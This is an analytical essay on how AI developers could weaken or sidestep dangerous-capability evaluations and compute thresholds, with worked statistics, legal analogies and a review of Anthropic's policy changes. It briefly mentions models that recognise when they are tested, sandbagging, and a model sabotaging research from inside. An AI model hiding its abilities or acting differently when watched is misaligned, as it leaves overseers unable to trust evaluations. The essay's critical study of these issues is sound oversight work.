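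AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman's website, gives another example, from a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench. On part of it, Anthropic measured 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already measured 0.51 for Sonnet 3.6. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic stated that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. There may be a good reason for this, but Anthropic did not give one.

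A single attempt can be a fair measure of reliability, and for some attacks a failed first attempt would alert the victim. Anthropic earlier planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because it expected anyone could easily improve on a 10% success rate. Moving from ten attempts to one is not in itself a sign of evasion, but it becomes one if the developer makes the change after seeing that the new model would cross the threshold under the old rule, or if it keeps the ten attempts for the benchmarks it uses in advertising.

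More effort may not help with newer models that can tell when they are being tested. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly argues that tests of what models can do covertly are weak, partly because they under-elicit the models' abilities and partly because a model could sandbag.

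### The screening cutoff

A strict cutoff saves money because it sends fewer harmless models on to full testing. Suppose a screen has 20 questions, and a model's success on each is independent of the others. A dangerous model answers each question correctly with probability 0.6, and a harmless one with probability 0.4. If the cutoff is 10 correct answers, the screen catches 87% of dangerous models and also flags 24% of harmless ones. A cutoff of 14 flags fewer than 1% of harmless models but catches only 25% of dangerous ones. Flagging a harmless model at this stage leads only to a fuller test, so it makes little sense to miss most of the dangerous models just to avoid a few of these false alarms.

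Outsiders can rarely check such figures. OpenAI's Deep Research system solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges, and the company concluded that its models did not succeed often enough to be dangerous. As AI Lab Watch complained, OpenAI didn't say what score would have counted as dangerous. Google DeepMind also left out its cutoffs for hacking, although its scores were low enough to make its conclusion believable.

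Anthropic's use of LAB-Bench, a biology test, is harder to explain. When it assessed Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic called the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. With Claude 4, it stated that its models were below the threshold on that test and didn't mention its earlier verdict. Going back to a test that one has declared unfit is a bad sign, whatever the reason. However, Anthropic accepted that Opus 4, the stronger Claude 4 model, might have dangerous biological abilities, and the dispute was over the weaker one, Sonnet 4.

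A saturated test is especially misleading in a screening stage meant to check whether a new model is better than the last. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes such a case. OpenAI gave its o3 model a virology test in a format with one correct choice per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. The test's maker, SecureBio, later ran both models in a harder format that required them to pick out every correct choice. There, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a real gain that the easier format had hidden. OpenAI can't fairly be blamed for ignoring SecureBio's advice, since SecureBio published the recommended format only after the o3 report came out, but that defense wouldn't apply to the same choice today.

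Tests can also have too few hard tasks to measure the most capable models precisely. The Decoder reports that METR used 228 tasks in 2026 to measure how long a task models can complete, and that only five would take a person 16 hours or more. METR therefore gave no precise figures for models above that level. It has since measured models on harder tasks.

Anthropic faced the same problem when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Most of its tests of autonomy were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticised this as far too coarse. If all 16 employees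 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have answered "unlikely". METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

### The human baseline

A model's test score means little without human scores on the same test. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added the expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison overstates the model's relative performance, because the experts took the test in the harder format. Even so, readers could not tell from the report how close the model was to expert level.

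The right baseline depends on the threshold. If the threshold concerns help for novices, the most direct experiment compares novices who have the model with novices who don't. Recruiting novices is slow, so developers often use expert scores as a substitute. A model that does clearly worse than experts on a well-built test is probably not much of a danger. But a model that beats experts isn't necessarily dangerous, because it can do well at multiple choice and still be useless to someone working in a laboratory. OpenAI could therefore reasonably deny that o3 had crossed its High level for biology even though the model matched or beat experts on three of four tests. But those tests could no longer rule out the danger, and, as AI Lab Watch objected, OpenAI did not explain what other evidence ruled it out.

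The choice of experts gives a developer more discretion. Suppose specialists average 45% on a test and the best of them scores 70%. A model that scores 60% beats the average but not the best specialist. A developer might prefer to compare the model with the best specialist because the threshold describes a world-class attacker, or with the average because it varies less from one group to another. Either is defensible if the developer keeps to it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends consistent testing protocols across models. By that standard, a developer needs a strong justification for switching from the average to the best specialist just as its model overtakes the average.

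### Combining the results

Suppose a protocol has three independent stages, so that a mistake at one does not make a mistake at another more likely. The stages have sensitivities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, and each also flags 10% of harmless models by mistake. If all three stages must flag a model to trigger the threshold, the protocol catches 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 57.6% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 0.1³ = 0.1% of harmless ones. If any one flag is enough, the protocol misses a dangerous model only when all three stages miss it, so it catches 1 − (0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2) = 99.6% of dangerous models, but it wrongly flags 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of harmless ones.

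| Rule for triggering | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three stages flag the model | 57.6% | 0.1% |
| At least two flag it | 92.8% | 2.8% |
| Any one flags it | 99.6% | 27.1% |

Requiring agreement can be reasonable when dangerous models are rare. If 10 of 1,000 model versions were dangerous, the any-flag rule would catch practically all 10, but it would also flag about 268 harmless ones. A company that had to halt work for each one would soon stop taking the alarm seriously. The all-flag rule would raise about one false alarm, but it would miss four of the dangerous models.

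The danger in the all-flag rule is easy to overlook because each stage looks reliable on its own. No stage misses more than one dangerous model in five, but the rule misses more than two in five. A two-out-of-three rule avoids most of the false alarms and still catches about nine of the 10 dangerous versions. A developer that cites false alarms to justify requiring every flag should be able to explain why two weren't enough.

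If a developer runs the second stage only when the first flags a model, the protocol can report a threshold crossing only when both stages flag that model. This is an agreement rule, even if nobody wrote it down, and it means the protocol can never be more sensitive than its initial screen. If the screen catches half of all dangerous models, the whole protocol can catch at most half, however good the laboratory study that follows. Adding another stage to confirm an alarm lowers sensitivity further. Including that stage in the original plan is ordinary caution about false alarms, but adding it after a model has been flagged is much more suspicious.

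Real stages aren't independent. Two tests that leave out the same tool will tend to miss the same models. With the sensitivities above, this overlap would raise the all-flag figure from 57.6% towards 80% and lower the any-flag figure from 99.6% towards 90%. So the any-flag rule is less safe in practice than it would be with independent stages, particularly if one team designed every stage using one method.

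Companies use both kinds of rule. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in this field because "it does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". This comes close to requiring success at every stage. An attacker must get through all the stages to build a weapon, so the rule has some logic, but an attacker who is stuck at only one stage needs help only there. In November 2026, Anthropic recommended the opposite approach for safety tests. In its simulated conversations, a model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point, Business Standard reports.

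### When testing stops

Testers have good reasons to repeat a test. Software crashes, a model may lose marks for the format of its answer, and scores vary from run to run. Repeating a test becomes a problem when testers do it only after unwelcome results.

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 0.8. The developer accepts a pass immediately but repeats the test after a flag, up to three runs in total, and clears the model if any run produces a pass. A dangerous model then triggers the threshold only if all three runs flag it, which has a probability of 0.8³ = 0.512 if the runs are independent. With up to ten runs, the probability falls to about 11%. The test itself is no less sensitive, and the pass that the developer publishes is genuine. If the developer instead always ran the test three times and used the majority result, the sensitivity would rise to 89.6%. In practice, runs of one model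 on the same questions tend to agree, so both the drop and the rise would be smaller.

Sequential testing, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, lets a tester check results along the way without invalidating them and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The tester first chooses the error rates, say a 5% chance of clearing a dangerous model and a 1% chance of flagging a harmless one. After each run, the tester calculates how many times more likely the results so far would be if the model were dangerous than if it were harmless. The error rates set approximate limits for this ratio. The tester declares the model dangerous if the ratio reaches 0.95/0.01 = 95, clears it if the ratio falls to 0.05/0.99 ≈ 0.051, and otherwise continues testing.

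Suppose the test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones. Each flag multiplies the ratio by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and each pass multiplies it by 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22. After two passes in a row, the ratio is about 0.049, and the tester can stop and clear the model. After two flags and then a pass, it is about 14, meaning a dangerous model is about 14 times as likely as a harmless one to produce that sequence. Under Wald's rule, the tester would have to keep testing, but the developer in the earlier example would clear the model on that third run.

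Clinical trials have a similar problem. If researchers check a trial of a useless drug five times, using the usual 5% significance level each time, they have about a 14% chance of wrongly declaring success. Group-sequential designs fix the number of checks in advance and make each one stricter. With five checks, Stuart Pocock's 1977 design uses a level of about 1.6% at each, which keeps the overall chance of a false success at 5%. An AI developer is tempted to stop at the first pass, just as a drug company is tempted to stop at the first success. Both can address this by writing down the number of runs and the stopping rule before seeing any results. A developer that discovers a real fault in its software can still run the test again, provided it looks for the same fault in the runs that went well.

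The closest published case of selective repetition is Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6. Five of the 16 employees initially answered something other than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged those five directly, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. That may be true, but some of the other 11 could also have misread the question, and a follow-up might have changed their answers in the opposite direction.

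METR rated the follow-ups as a minor issue. It saw no reason in the summaries it received to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, though it warned that people may find it harder to give an alarming answer in conversation than in a survey. It was also concerned about the survey's wording. Employees could see from the title and opening line that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached the next safety level, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

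In its original review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had made a more serious mistake by counting a missing answer as a negative. One of the five had never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and prepared a second version of its review on that assumption. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a risky field of research. With only Anthropic's original evidence, it would probably have disagreed.

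### What the developer reports

Developers have strong reasons to keep parts of a test secret. A question about making a pathogen may itself be dangerous, and a published question can end up in the next model's training data. But these reasons explain only some of what developers leave out. Reed and colleagues compared the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, fully or partly, by at least one report. No report met the other seven. For instance, none gave full details of its elicitation or stated concretely what result would have overturned its conclusions. These reports were among the most detailed of their time and came out before STREAM existed.

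The checklist still gives a developer credit for details withheld for security reasons if an outside party confirms them. This makes other omissions easier to judge. Protecting a question about pathogens can't explain why a developer leaves out the number of attempts or an expert score that is already public. It is an even worse sign if the developer publishes these details for tests its model passes comfortably but omits them for close ones.

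How much outside review helps depends on what the reviewers can examine. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most evaluation reports omit the auditors' level of access, backgrounds and conflicts of interest, so readers may not learn how limited a review was.

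Anthropic gave METR much more information than usual for the study of its research speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted from the public version most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that concerned METR (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The defence is plausible, but a company with something to hide could make it too. In Anthropic's favour, it let METR publish its main conclusions freely and list which kinds of evidence were missing.

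OpenAI tried a less demanding arrangement with GPT-5 in 2025. METR sent the company an "assurance checklist" of questions meant to establish whether the test results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence in the results, though METR had to trust that the answers were true.

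## When small steps should be counted together

If a rule compares each model only with the previous one, and each is only slightly better, a developer can report every score honestly and never run a full test. Dangerous abilities can then build up over a year of small releases. The obvious remedy is to count the steps together, but someone has to decide where the count starts and what it includes.

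### Updates of 1.5 times

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for full testing once a model's Effective Compute had risen fourfold. Suppose a developer under a similar rule releases an update every two months, each with 1.5 times the Effective Compute of the one before. Whether the rule ever applies depends on which older model the developer compares each update with.

| Update | Compared with the last release | Compared with the last full test |
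|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Third | 1.5 | 3.38 |
| Fourth | 1.5 | 5.06 (full testing) |

If the ratio is measured from the last release, it never reaches 4, even though after ten updates the model has almost 58 times the Effective Compute of the last fully tested model. If it is measured from the last full test, the fourth update triggers full testing and the count starts again. Larger steps can also get around the release-based rule, since two updates of 3.9 times each increase Effective Compute more than 15-fold.

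Anthropic measured from the last full test, and its separate six-month condition could have caught this developer at the third update.

A developer can pass the fourfold threshold without noticing if it adds gains instead of multiplying them. With gains of 50% per update, the sum doesn't reach fourfold until the sixth update, when the true figure is above 11. Measurement errors multiply too. If the developer measures each gain as 1.4 times instead of 1.5, the total after four updates comes to 3.84 instead of 5.06 and stays below the threshold. Comparing the newest model directly with the last fully tested one avoids both problems. The developer also has to be strict about what counts as a full test, because labelling a quick check after the third update as one would reset the total to 1.

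Frequent small updates are poor evidence of evasion, because they also fix faults sooner and customers like them. The developer's choice of baseline is better evidence. Staff may find it convenient to compare a new model with the one already in service, but this is only slightly easier than comparing it with the last fully tested model, whose scores the developer should still have on file.

### Four ways to save training compute

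Unlike Effective Compute, the compute thresholds in law depend only on the number of operations, and some techniques produce the same ability with far fewer operations. Pistillo and Villalobos analysed four such techniques in January 2025. They considered two thresholds, the EU's 10²⁵ operations and the 10²⁶ operations in a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The simplest technique is fine-tuning. A developer whose model is below the threshold can keep training it on general data instead of training a bigger one from scratch. If the rule doesn't cover fine-tuning, the extra operations aren't counted. Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or several. For example, a developer might train a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then fine-tune it three times, with 8 × 10²⁴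 operations each time. Each round uses only 10% of the original compute, but together they use 30%, so they would count, and the total of 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations would exceed the American threshold.

The 15% floor comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of how training improves models. A model's loss, its average error in predicting text, fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. The results varied by about 1%, so 2% was the smallest drop that could be distinguished from noise with 95% confidence. That drop takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more, which Pistillo and Villalobos round up. The floor therefore marks the smallest detectable improvement in general ability and is little guide to danger. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge exceptions, citing a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

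The second technique is to reuse an existing model. In distillation, a new "student" model learns from the outputs of an older "teacher". In kickstarting, the student also learns from a teacher but can surpass it. Reincarnation applies a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A developer could train a teacher above the threshold, keep it unreleased, and sell only a student below it. Pistillo and Villalobos call this an "incognito" model.

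They offer two remedies for reuse. A regulator could cover every student model whose teacher was over the threshold, or it could lower the threshold tenfold for reused models. The second remedy depends on their rough estimate that reuse saves 90% of training. They infer this partly from the size of distilled models, but a model a tenth the size of its teacher has not necessarily taken a tenth of the training. In one set of experiments they cite, distillation reduced training by 60%, a factor of 2.5. Reincarnation reduced it by a factor of 10 to 15 when the new model only had to match the old one, but by a factor of 2 to 5 when it had to do better. The first remedy needs no such estimate, but it requires the regulator to know about teachers that never reach the market.

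In model expansion, the third technique, a developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model and continues training. Because part of the larger model is already trained, it learns faster and needs 20% to 76% less computation than one trained from scratch. A model that would have taken 2 × 10²⁵ operations from scratch might take as few as 4.8 × 10²⁴. Pistillo and Villalobos propose halving the threshold for expanded models, or cutting it to a fifth to be cautious.

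The last technique moves computing from training to use, for example by having the model produce many answers and keep the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that raising the computing per request by a factor of 100 to 1,000 is worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, raising it further substitutes for even more training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations would normally use about 10¹¹ per request. If the developer let it use 10¹⁴, they would treat it as a model trained with 10²⁶, ten times the EU threshold.

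This remedy is the hardest to enforce. A developer can raise the limit on computing per request long after release, without any training, and customers may be able to choose the setting themselves. Pistillo and Villalobos concede that the hundreds of models that might become relevant could be difficult to monitor, and that the high cost of each request may make the technique unattractive as a way to avoid the threshold. They note that most of their savings figures come from experiments designed for other purposes. The figures are therefore better evidence that the loopholes are large than that any particular adjusted threshold is right.

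### What the EU and California add up

The EU's counting rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. California's rule is in the text of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces.

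| What might count | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| The developer's own later training | Counts, before and after release | Counts |
| Producing artificial training data | Counts, unless the data are publicly accessible | No specific rule |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Does not count | No specific rule |
| Testing the model | Does not count | No specific rule |
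| Another company's modification | Separate one-third test | No separate test |
| Computing at the time of use | No rule for adding it | No rule for adding it |

Under the EU rules, a developer can't restart the count of training compute by giving an update a new name. The European Commission says a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, the main round of training on a broad mass of data. Any later work on the model by the developer, or on the developer's behalf, counts as part of the same model. A developer that expects to stay below 10²⁵ operations must still track the total throughout the model's life, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed or will cross the threshold.

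If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computing used to generate all 100. If it builds on the weights of an existing model, it must also count the computing that produced them. Including that computing closes part of the expansion loophole, since two stages of 6 × 10²⁴ operations add up to 1.2 × 10²⁵. But the count doesn't adjust for the computing that expansion saves, so an expanded model with a total under 10²⁵ is below the threshold however capable it is.

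When a model is distilled, the European Commission does not count the computing used to train the teacher toward the student's total, which is the opposite of what Pistillo and Villalobos recommended. A developer could therefore train a teacher with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and release a student that counts for only 4 × 10²⁴. Two other passages might limit this. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that blur the line between one model and the next, which suggests that a student might be part of its teacher's lifecycle. It also treats a model as being on the market if the developer uses it internally for a process essential to a product, so an unreleased teacher might have to meet requirements of its own. It is unclear how these passages fit with the exclusion.

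A company that modifies somebody else's model faces a different test. It becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This test never applies to the original developer, as the law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025). The underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication of that.

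This test leaves a gap when different companies train the same model in turn. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold, and an independent company adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The addition is 31% of the original, so the second company does not become a provider under the one-third test. The combined model has taken 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations, but neither company automatically takes on the duties for systemic risk. The Commission can still designate a model below the compute threshold. A third company might add another 30%, and the guidelines on modification don't settle whether successive companies' contributions are counted together.

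The tolerance for measurement error leaves developers some further slack. The European Commission accepts a developer's best estimate if it is accurate to within 30%, so a model honestly reported at 9 × 10²⁴ operations could have taken 1.17 × 10²⁵. Developers need some tolerance, especially before training is complete, but they must document their method and assumptions, so an outsider can check whether the same developer always rounds down near the threshold.

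California's Act, as reproduced by AGORA, counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. It has no one-third test and sets no minimum size for a modification. If a company adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations to another company's model that took 9 × 10²⁵, the model's total is over 10²⁶. But it is unclear whether the company that added to it becomes a "frontier developer", because the definition refers to computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use".

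In California, small steps can still matter after a model crosses the threshold. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, and large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. A developer could define a substantial modification as a fourfold rise in Effective Compute since the last release. Under that rule, the developer in the worked example would never have to report an update as substantially modified. If it measured from the last full assessment instead, it would report every fourth update. Readers can at least see which baseline a developer uses, because the Act requires it to describe its method.

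### The step transaction doctrine

Counting operations doesn't require anyone to explain why a developer took several steps, but US tax courts often ask why a taxpayer did. Under the step transaction doctrine, a court can treat formally separate transactions as one and tax the overall result. The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine* quotes the Tax Court as saying that when a taxpayer wants to get from point A to point D and stops at B and C only to change the tax, the court is "not bound by the twisted path". In *Commissioner v. Clark* (1989), quoted by API Exchange, the Supreme Court explained that linking interdependent steps allows tax to be based on "a realistic view of the entire transaction".

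Courts use three tests. Under the end-result test, they combine steps that were parts of one plan to reach a particular result. If the developer in the worked example had decided at the start to build a model with 5.06 times the Effective Compute, and divided the work into four releases, a court would treat the releases as one increase and require full testing. If the developer had improved the model as opportunities arose, without a plan for where to stop, the court would probably count the updates separately. The outcome depends on evidence such as roadmaps and internal messages.

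Under the interdependence test, steps count together if one would have been pointless without the others. Most model updates would count as independent, because customers can use one update even if the next never appears. A release that goes to three customers for one day, only to provide a fresh baseline for the next model, would be pointless on its own, so it would count together with what followed.

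The binding-commitment test is the narrowest. It combines steps only if the parties were already obliged to complete the later ones when they took the first. It would apply to a developer that, before releasing its first update, had signed a contract to deliver the fourth, but few developers need such a contract to keep improving their own models. According to California Tax Lawyer (2002), most courts consider the test far too rigid, and the Tax Court warned that insisting on it would make the doctrine "a dead letter".

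A land deal in New Mexico shows how much can escape being counted together. In January 2001, the Klauer family's company gave a conservation trust options to buy a property called the Taos Valley Overlook in phases. Over three years, the company claimed tax deductions for selling to a charity below market value, and the tax authority argued that the sales were one transaction. The trust eventually bought the whole property, as Wood LLP's *Don't Forget the Step Transaction Doctrine* recounts, but the court allowed the deductions. Missouri Southern State University's *William R. Klauer et al. v. Commissioner* explains that the trust had no obligation to buy all three parcels and could have exercised each option separately, depending on how much money Congress provided.

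A developer could likewise argue that it didn't know whether there would be a fourth update, and that each of the first three was worth having. In tax law, that may be a good reason to treat the steps separately, because the court is deciding what the parties really agreed to. It is a much weaker reason to skip a safety test, because four updates produce the same model whether or not the developer planned them.

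### Splitting projects in environmental law

European environmental law is a closer model for a safety test. An EU directive requires authorities to assess the environmental effects of certain large projects before approving them, and some of its thresholds depend on size. Developers and authorities can avoid a threshold by dividing a road or a power line into sections that each fall below it, a practice known as salami-slicing.

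One such case concerned a power line that crossed a national border. Overhead lines of at least 220 kilovolts need an assessment if they are longer than 15 kilometres, but less than 15 kilometres of this one lay in the country whose authorities had to decide. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that those authorities had to count the whole line, according to the extract on InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law. The Court reasoned that splitting a project must not defeat the directive's purpose when the parts together are likely to have significant effects.

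The Court had said the same about works on Madrid's M-30 ring road, in a case summarised by JASPERS (2016), an EU advisory programme. The road was almost complete by the time the Court ruled, according to Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment*. Counting steps together too late would be worse for an AI model with published weights, because nobody can recall the copies. The developer therefore needs to keep a running total before each release.

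The Court's reasoning suggests full testing at the fourth update in the worked example, because the likely combined effect of the updates matters whether or not the developer planned them as a series. But the number 4 doesn't come from that reasoning. A rule still has to define how large a combined improvement is significant, and updates that improve only translation and image editing may not increase the danger of a biological weapon.

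British courts have worked out when several developments count as one project. Estates Gazette's *Environmental impact assessment and artificial project splitting* describes a 2013 Court of Appeal decision that a biomass plant and a heat and power plant about a kilometre apart, with an underground pipe to carry gas from one to the other, were a single project. The more general test in Brodies' *Environmental impact assessment recent caselaw on the project and cumulative assessment* is whether a development is in reality an integral part of an "inevitably more substantial development". This test resembles the interdependence test in tax law, and under it model updates would often count as separate.

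Even when projects are separate, their combined effects must be considered. In *Larkfleet*, a case about a relief road and a nearby housing development, the Court of Appeal held that a cumulative effect does not by itself make two sets of works one project. Hawkins, in *Case law when two developments constitute a single project*, explains that each project's assessment must still include the cumulative effects. Local Government Lawyer's *When two become one* adds that builders must already consider other developments when they ask whether a project needs an assessment.

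This suits staged testing well because the four updates can remain separate products with their own release dates, and nobody has to prove that they were secretly a single product. The developer only has to count the first three when deciding whether the fourth needs a full test.

### Does counting everything catch ordinary engineering?

Nearly every model builds on earlier work, and developers improve their models constantly. If every improvement counts forever, even a careful developer that has done nothing unusual will eventually cross a fixed threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos raise this objection themselves. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the resources used for the original training, and by the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone, too many for any regulator to follow.

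A strict count can also discourage safety work. Suppose training a model has taken 9.95 × 10²⁴ operations when its developer finds that it gives dangerous answers. Retraining it to refuse takes another 10²³ operations, which puts the model over the EU threshold even though it is now safer. The European Commission counts any computing that directly changes a model's parameters, with no exception for safety training.

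One response is to set a floor below which further training does not count. The 15% floor proposed by Pistillo and Villalobos would exclude that safety training and most fine-tuning by small companies. They estimate that, at the level of 10²⁶ operations, 15% would cost more than $15 million, so the rule would mainly affect large organisations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* similarly defends the one-third test for outside companies, saying that most fine-tuning and minor modifications will stay outside the provider's duties. However, a developer could split a large change into steps that each fall below the floor, unless the floor applies to the running total, as Pistillo and Villalobos recommend.

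Another reply is that a developer whose model passes 10²⁵ operations can argue to the European Commission that the model lacks abilities matching those of the most advanced models. That standard rises as the best models improve, so the developer of an ordinary model that slowly accumulates training has a reasonable case. The developer bears the burden of proof, its duties continue while the Commission decides, and it can't rely on promises of good safeguards.

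The burden is even smaller under a testing rule like the one in the worked example. Twelve updates over two years would require three full tests, which would cost $3 million at $1 million each, and the developer could release the other nine updates after screening alone. It would run the same three tests whether it had planned the updates to avoid testing or had never thought about the rule. The objection is stronger against compute thresholds that immediately impose lasting duties, so a floor and a right to contest the result are most useful there.

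## Changing or narrowly reading a threshold as a model nears it

A developer that wrote its own threshold can stay below it without weakening a test or splitting an update, by rewriting the threshold or reading it more narrowly than outsiders did. Either may be honest. AI companies wrote their first safety frameworks before they had models near the dangerous levels, and they got some things wrong. They tend to discover these mistakes when a model comes close to a threshold, because that is when they first have to apply it. Honest corrections and evasions therefore often happen at the same stage.

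Anthropic's policy is a good case for studying the difference because the company keeps a public changelog. It published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026.

### Anthropic's looser testing rules of October 2024

Anthropic's original policy required stronger safeguards for any model that crossed a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability to keep itself running and spread without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, the company would now do more testing and speed up its work on safeguards, but the company no longer had to put them in place. Anthropic explained that it had chosen the threshold while still learning about the threats, and that it now believed these abilities, at the levels first considered, did not call for ASL-3 protections.

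Both an honest developer and an evasive one would give that reason, and the changelog contains no analysis that would let a reader check it. In Anthropic's favour, the same update added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI development, which might outpace the company's ability to assess new risks.

Anthropic's update also doubled one of the intervals between full tests, from three months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods to six. The company said the shorter interval had led its teams to test often when they should have been testing thoroughly and improving their methods. This is believable, since a full assessment and the decision after it were supposed to take about a month. But the change also meant that a model could improve for twice as long before anyone examined it fully.

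The third change removed a safety margin. The old policy called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a capability threshold. If a model becomes dangerous at 6 units of Effective Compute, that buffer puts the warning level at 1 unit. A model that passes a full test just below 1 unit can grow fourfold before the next one, to just under 4 units, so it is tested again before it becomes dangerous. Without the buffer, the warning level is 6 units, and a model that passes just below that level can reach almost 24 before the next full test.

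Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how much a model would improve, because it thought the science of testing was too immature to say exactly how large the buffer should be. That is a fair objection to the specific figure of six, but a developer that doesn't know how far its model is from danger would normally want a wider margin. An informal estimate can also shrink when a launch is near.

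The same update replaced a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation with a standard of matching the effort a real attacker would make. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, because Anthropic said its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Instead, the company would have to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. This made the policy stricter by putting the burden of proof on Anthropic, but it also made it looser, because a developer that hasn't named its tests can choose its evidence after seeing the scores.

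### Two changes before Claude Opus 4

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define each safety level before it reached the one below. It would define ASL-4, for example, by the time it had an ASL-3 model. The promise stopped the company from deciding what the next level meant when it already had a model that might have reached it.

Anthropic dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, less than eight weeks before it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It said the promise added needless complexity because capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels. It committed instead to reconsidering all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. The same update added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately well-resourced states.

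Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on the day of the release, objected that the company had abandoned one of its earliest promises without clearly saying so. The main page listing changes to the policy did not flag the removal, but a marked-up copy linked from that page discussed it. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". The company later pointed out that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. But the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching those thresholds, and the new policy did not include them. When Anthropic announced that it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections for Opus 4, outsiders had no earlier list of tests to check that conclusion against.

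The second change came on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release. It narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard, which defines the attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

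This standard is a safety threshold, because a model that needs ASL-3 protections has to wait until the company meets it. This means Anthropic made a safety threshold easier to meet just before one of its models first needed those protections. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. It said a trick prompt that defeats all the safeguards was likelier to cause this than theft, and that the few employees who could steal a model added little to the risk. For the threshold about automating AI research, the company was mostly worried about a model sabotaging its work from inside, which doesn't require theft.

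One weakness in the argument is that a single employee who steals the weights and publishes them gives everybody an unguarded model, so the number of possible thieves matters less than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic could also have made the argument months earlier, because it doesn't depend on anything the company had only just learned. It is unclear from the changelog whether Anthropic could have met the old standard by the release date. Knowing that would do more than anything else to settle whether the change was a correction.

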